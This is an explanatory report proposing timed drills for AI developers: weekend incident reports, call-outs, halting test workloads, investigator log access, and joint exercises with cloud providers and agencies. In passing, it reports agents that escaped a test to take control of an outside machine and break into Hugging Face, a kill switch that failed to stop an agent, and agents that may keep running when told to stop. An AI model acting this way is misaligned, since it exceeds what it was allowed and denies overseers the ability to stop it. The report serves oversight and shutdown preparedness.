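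In October 2026, *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, in Tom's Hardware, relayed an Axios report that Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers were privately working through scenarios in which an AI system disrupts banks, telecommunications, power or water. Some of the planning concerned how to educate Congress afterwards. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company holds exercises in which teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". These sound like tabletop exercises, which would not show how long it takes to reach an executive on a Saturday. None of the companies has published results.

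There is very little outside evidence about developers' drills. The Future of Life Institute's survey, described earlier, relies on the companies' own answers. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that seven had fairly stable arrangements for sharing warnings and cases across borders and holding joint exercises. About 40% had fairly stable arrangements for responding to incidents and learning from them. These ratings cover governments, are based on public documents up to the end of August, and don't show whether anyone in those countries could stop an agent.

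SC Media's *Effective incident response plans elusive for most cybersecurity teams* reports that 73% of respondents to a survey by the security firm Sygnia said their organisation would not be fully ready for a serious cyber incident. Sygnia sells help with such incidents, and the survey was about companies in general, not AI developers.

Practical tests are more convincing than surveys, in which a prepared organisation and an unprepared one might give the same answers. CISA has shown that such tests can tell the two apart. Two operators of critical infrastructure asked the agency to attack their networks as a test. Bennet (2026) reports in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* that CISA's team took over several workstations at the first organisation and moved on to other systems without the security staff noticing. At the second, the staff caught and isolated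 the initial intrusion.

### Five tests with pass marks

The pass marks should depend on the time available to respond. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI gained full control of a machine outside their test about four hours after the first alert. A developer could therefore aim to halt its agents within two hours of a warning, which would leave a margin. The programme below divides those two hours into 30 minutes each for reading the report, finding the responsible team, deciding and halting the agents. These times are suggestions, and a developer whose agents work faster will need shorter ones.

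| Test | What to measure | How often | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider reports a suspected incident at a weekend | Time until someone who can open an incident reads it, and until that person finds the team responsible | Every quarter | Read within 30 minutes, team found within an hour |
| Call-out of the person who may order a stop | Time from the first call to a decision, with the first person on the list unavailable | Every month | A decision within 30 minutes |
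| Halt of a harmless test workload | Time from the order to the last sign of activity on any machine | Every month, and before any restart after an incident | Everything stopped and its access cancelled within 30 minutes |
| Log access for an outside investigator | Time from the call until the investigator can read the records, and whether they are complete | Twice a year | Reading within four hours, and a correct account of a planted event by the next day |
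| Joint exercise with a cloud provider and a government agency | Time until the provider isolates the right test account, and whether the agency receives evidence it can use | Every year | Account isolated within an hour, usable evidence the same day |

Someone outside the response team should choose the date and hour of the first four tests. Even passing every monthly test for a year rules out only failure rates above about 22%, so a developer should look at response times as well as the number of passes.

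The test report should resemble what a real victim would send. It might come from an unfamiliar address and contain a server name, a time and a few lines from a log, with no mention of which model or team is involved. One senior manager should know about the drill in advance and be able to stop it before staff alert the police or a regulator.

The call-out tests whether it is clear who can make decisions, as well as whether people can be reached by phone. The trade site SocPub cites a 2025 survey, without naming it, in which 41% of respondents said that uncertainty about who had the final say had delayed critical actions. In Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, a consultant who runs exercises for energy companies mentions adding complications such as a chief information officer stuck in a lift. A developer can get much the same effect by telling the first person on the call-out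 list not to answer.

It is harder to settle who has the authority to stop an AI agent once it is working inside a customer's business. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether it should be the vendor or the customer's chief information officer, since a shutdown could disrupt critical services. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to halt them, but a company with those means could still lose hours looking for someone willing to use them.

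To test the halt, the developer can run a program that does pointless arithmetic on several machines, including some rented from a cloud provider. The timekeeper should check the provider's activity records as well as the developer's own, in case the developer has lost track of a machine. Tom's Hardware mentions a start-up that paused its testing after a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

Passing a drill with a harmless arithmetic program shows that the staff and the switch work, but not that a real agent would stop, because the program will not try to keep going. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill" to test this, in which the organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they are doing nothing and can no longer reach any system. The drill has to include agents working as a team, because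 testing them one at a time can miss what they do together. A developer should try this only after the harmless drill works reliably.

The outside investigator can use the records of the same harmless workload, so the developer does not have to open its most sensitive files for a drill. An observer plants a small event in the workload, such as a program copying a marked file, and the investigator has to find out what happened and in what order. The investigator's account and password should already exist. The drill will also reveal delays in granting access, such as company lawyers needing a week to approve it.

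Participants in the joint exercise should agree beforehand on what counts as success. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* gives the example of a security team that spots an intruder using stolen credentials. The analyst does not know who can approve disabling the account, and the notice to a federal partner lacks the technical evidence the partner needs to act. If the team counted the alert as success, it would record a pass despite both failures.

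The exercise should also establish what the government could do if the company failed to act. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to a runaway system quickly. If a company did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court. The paper adds that current proposals focus on who should make the decision and neglect how anyone would carry it out. If an exercise shows officials that their agency has no authority to cut the power, they can remove that step from their response plan.

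None of the five tests shows whether a developer can notice its own runaway agent. In July, noticing one took nearly 12 days. Testers can check for this with what the agencies call canaries, traps placed where no agent should go. A tester sets one off at a random hour and times how long staff take to respond. A developer that can run only one more test should probably choose this one.

### An invented example: 15 hours from report to halt

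Suppose an AI developer runs the first three tests as one drill. An outsider, acting as a hospital's security team, writes to the developer's published address at 1 am on a Saturday.

| Step | Hours taken | Time when finished |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reads the report | 9 | 10 am |
| Staff find out which team owns the agents | 3 | 1 pm |
| A manager with the authority to stop them decides to do so | 2 | 3 pm |
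| Engineers halt the test workload | 1 | 4 pm |
| Total | 15 | |

In the July incident, a 15-hour response would have been fast enough to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face if the warning had come when the agents first reached the internet, but far too slow on 19 July. The full response time is longer than 15 hours because a victim can report an intrusion only after noticing it. The developer might record only six hours if it starts counting when somebody opens the message.

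The next table shows what each remedy would save if it cut its step to 30 minutes.

| Remedy | Hours from report to halt | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | |
| Someone reads reports at all hours | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| An up-to-date list of which team owns each test | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Deputies with written authority to order a stop | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| A faster halt | 14.5 | 0.5 |
| The last three remedies together | 10.5 | 4.5 |
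| All four remedies | 2 | 13 |

Reading the reports promptly saves almost twice as much time as the other three remedies combined. Speeding up the halt is the most interesting engineering problem but saves the least time. A developer that has worked hard on its shutdown mechanism may therefore overestimate how quickly it could stop an incident.

The nine-hour wait is not unusually bad. If staff read a mailbox only from nine to five on weekdays, a report that arrives at a random time will wait about 15 hours on average, and one that arrives just after five on a Friday will wait 64 hours.

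The four remedies together bring the time down to two hours, but an easier change would achieve the same reduction. The developer could let whoever reads the report pause every test of the kind it describes, and look for the responsible team afterwards. Reading would take half an hour, deciding another half hour, and halting the tests an hour. In SC Media, an executive at the security firm BeyondTrust similarly argues that companies should contain an attack before they investigate it, using powers that managers have approved in advance.

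One mistaken or malicious report could stop a lot of innocent work. Whoever reads the report would need a short checklist, with items such as whether the server it names really belongs to the company. An interruption of a few hours seems acceptable for tests of hacking ability with reduced safeguards, but it may not be for a model that hospitals are using.

### Objections to the programme

Companies can object to the cost of exercises, but most of the programme is far cheaper. Twelve call-outs a year, each taking three people half an hour, add up to 18 hours of work. SocPub puts a tabletop exercise at up to tens of thousands of dollars, and a joint exercise with a cloud provider and a federal agency could cost much more. A tabletop exercise can be short, though. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute one about the failure of a fictional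 AI system.

The largest expense is having someone read reports at all hours. A dedicated desk would need at least five people to cover the 168 hours in a week. But a large developer already has security staff on call and can send the reports to them.

For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and specialists to rank possible AI security projects. Incident response frameworks and playbooks ranked third for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell related services.

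A more serious objection is that an outside investigator might see trade secrets or customers' data, and an attacker could learn from a published failure when the company responds slowly. Using a harmless workload in a drill avoids most of the risk of exposing confidential data, but in a real incident the investigator would need the real records. MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's workshop saw the same conflict between keeping prompts and outputs as evidence and protecting the private information in them. This is another reason to agree on the terms of access beforehand.

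After correcting a fault, a developer could publish the number of tests, the number of failures and the slowest time. These figures would tell the public a good deal while revealing very little to an attacker. Lawyers may still advise against publishing them. The National Law Review summary suggests having a lawyer direct investigations and after-action reports where appropriate, to preserve legal protections. This may protect the company in court, but it can also keep other developers from learning about a fault they share. Gekker and colleagues note that failures found by one organisation often remain unknown to others until they happen again.

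NIST, NSA and CISA expect new technical solutions to keep changing how companies apply their practices, so any guidance may soon be out of date. The tests should last longer than advice about particular tools, because a developer can measure the time between a report and a halt whatever technology it uses. The pass marks will need updating sooner, because agents that work twice as fast may leave half the time to stop them. A developer should recalculate the pass marks whenever it starts testing a much more capable model. Once the time available falls below about half an hour, the developer will need an automatic stop that it has already tested.

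Finally, drills may give false reassurance. A security researcher quoted by Hurley complains that tabletop exercises without a clear aim become "infosec Dungeons and Dragons" with no measurable result. Developers have disclosed too little about their exercises for anyone to rule this out. The five tests are harder to pass by talking, but a company could still warn the weekend staff or choose an easy workload. An outsider should pick the hour, record the times and tell the board about every failure. If the company passes everything in the first year, the outsider should make the next tests harder, for example by staging two incidents at once or sending the report on a public holiday.
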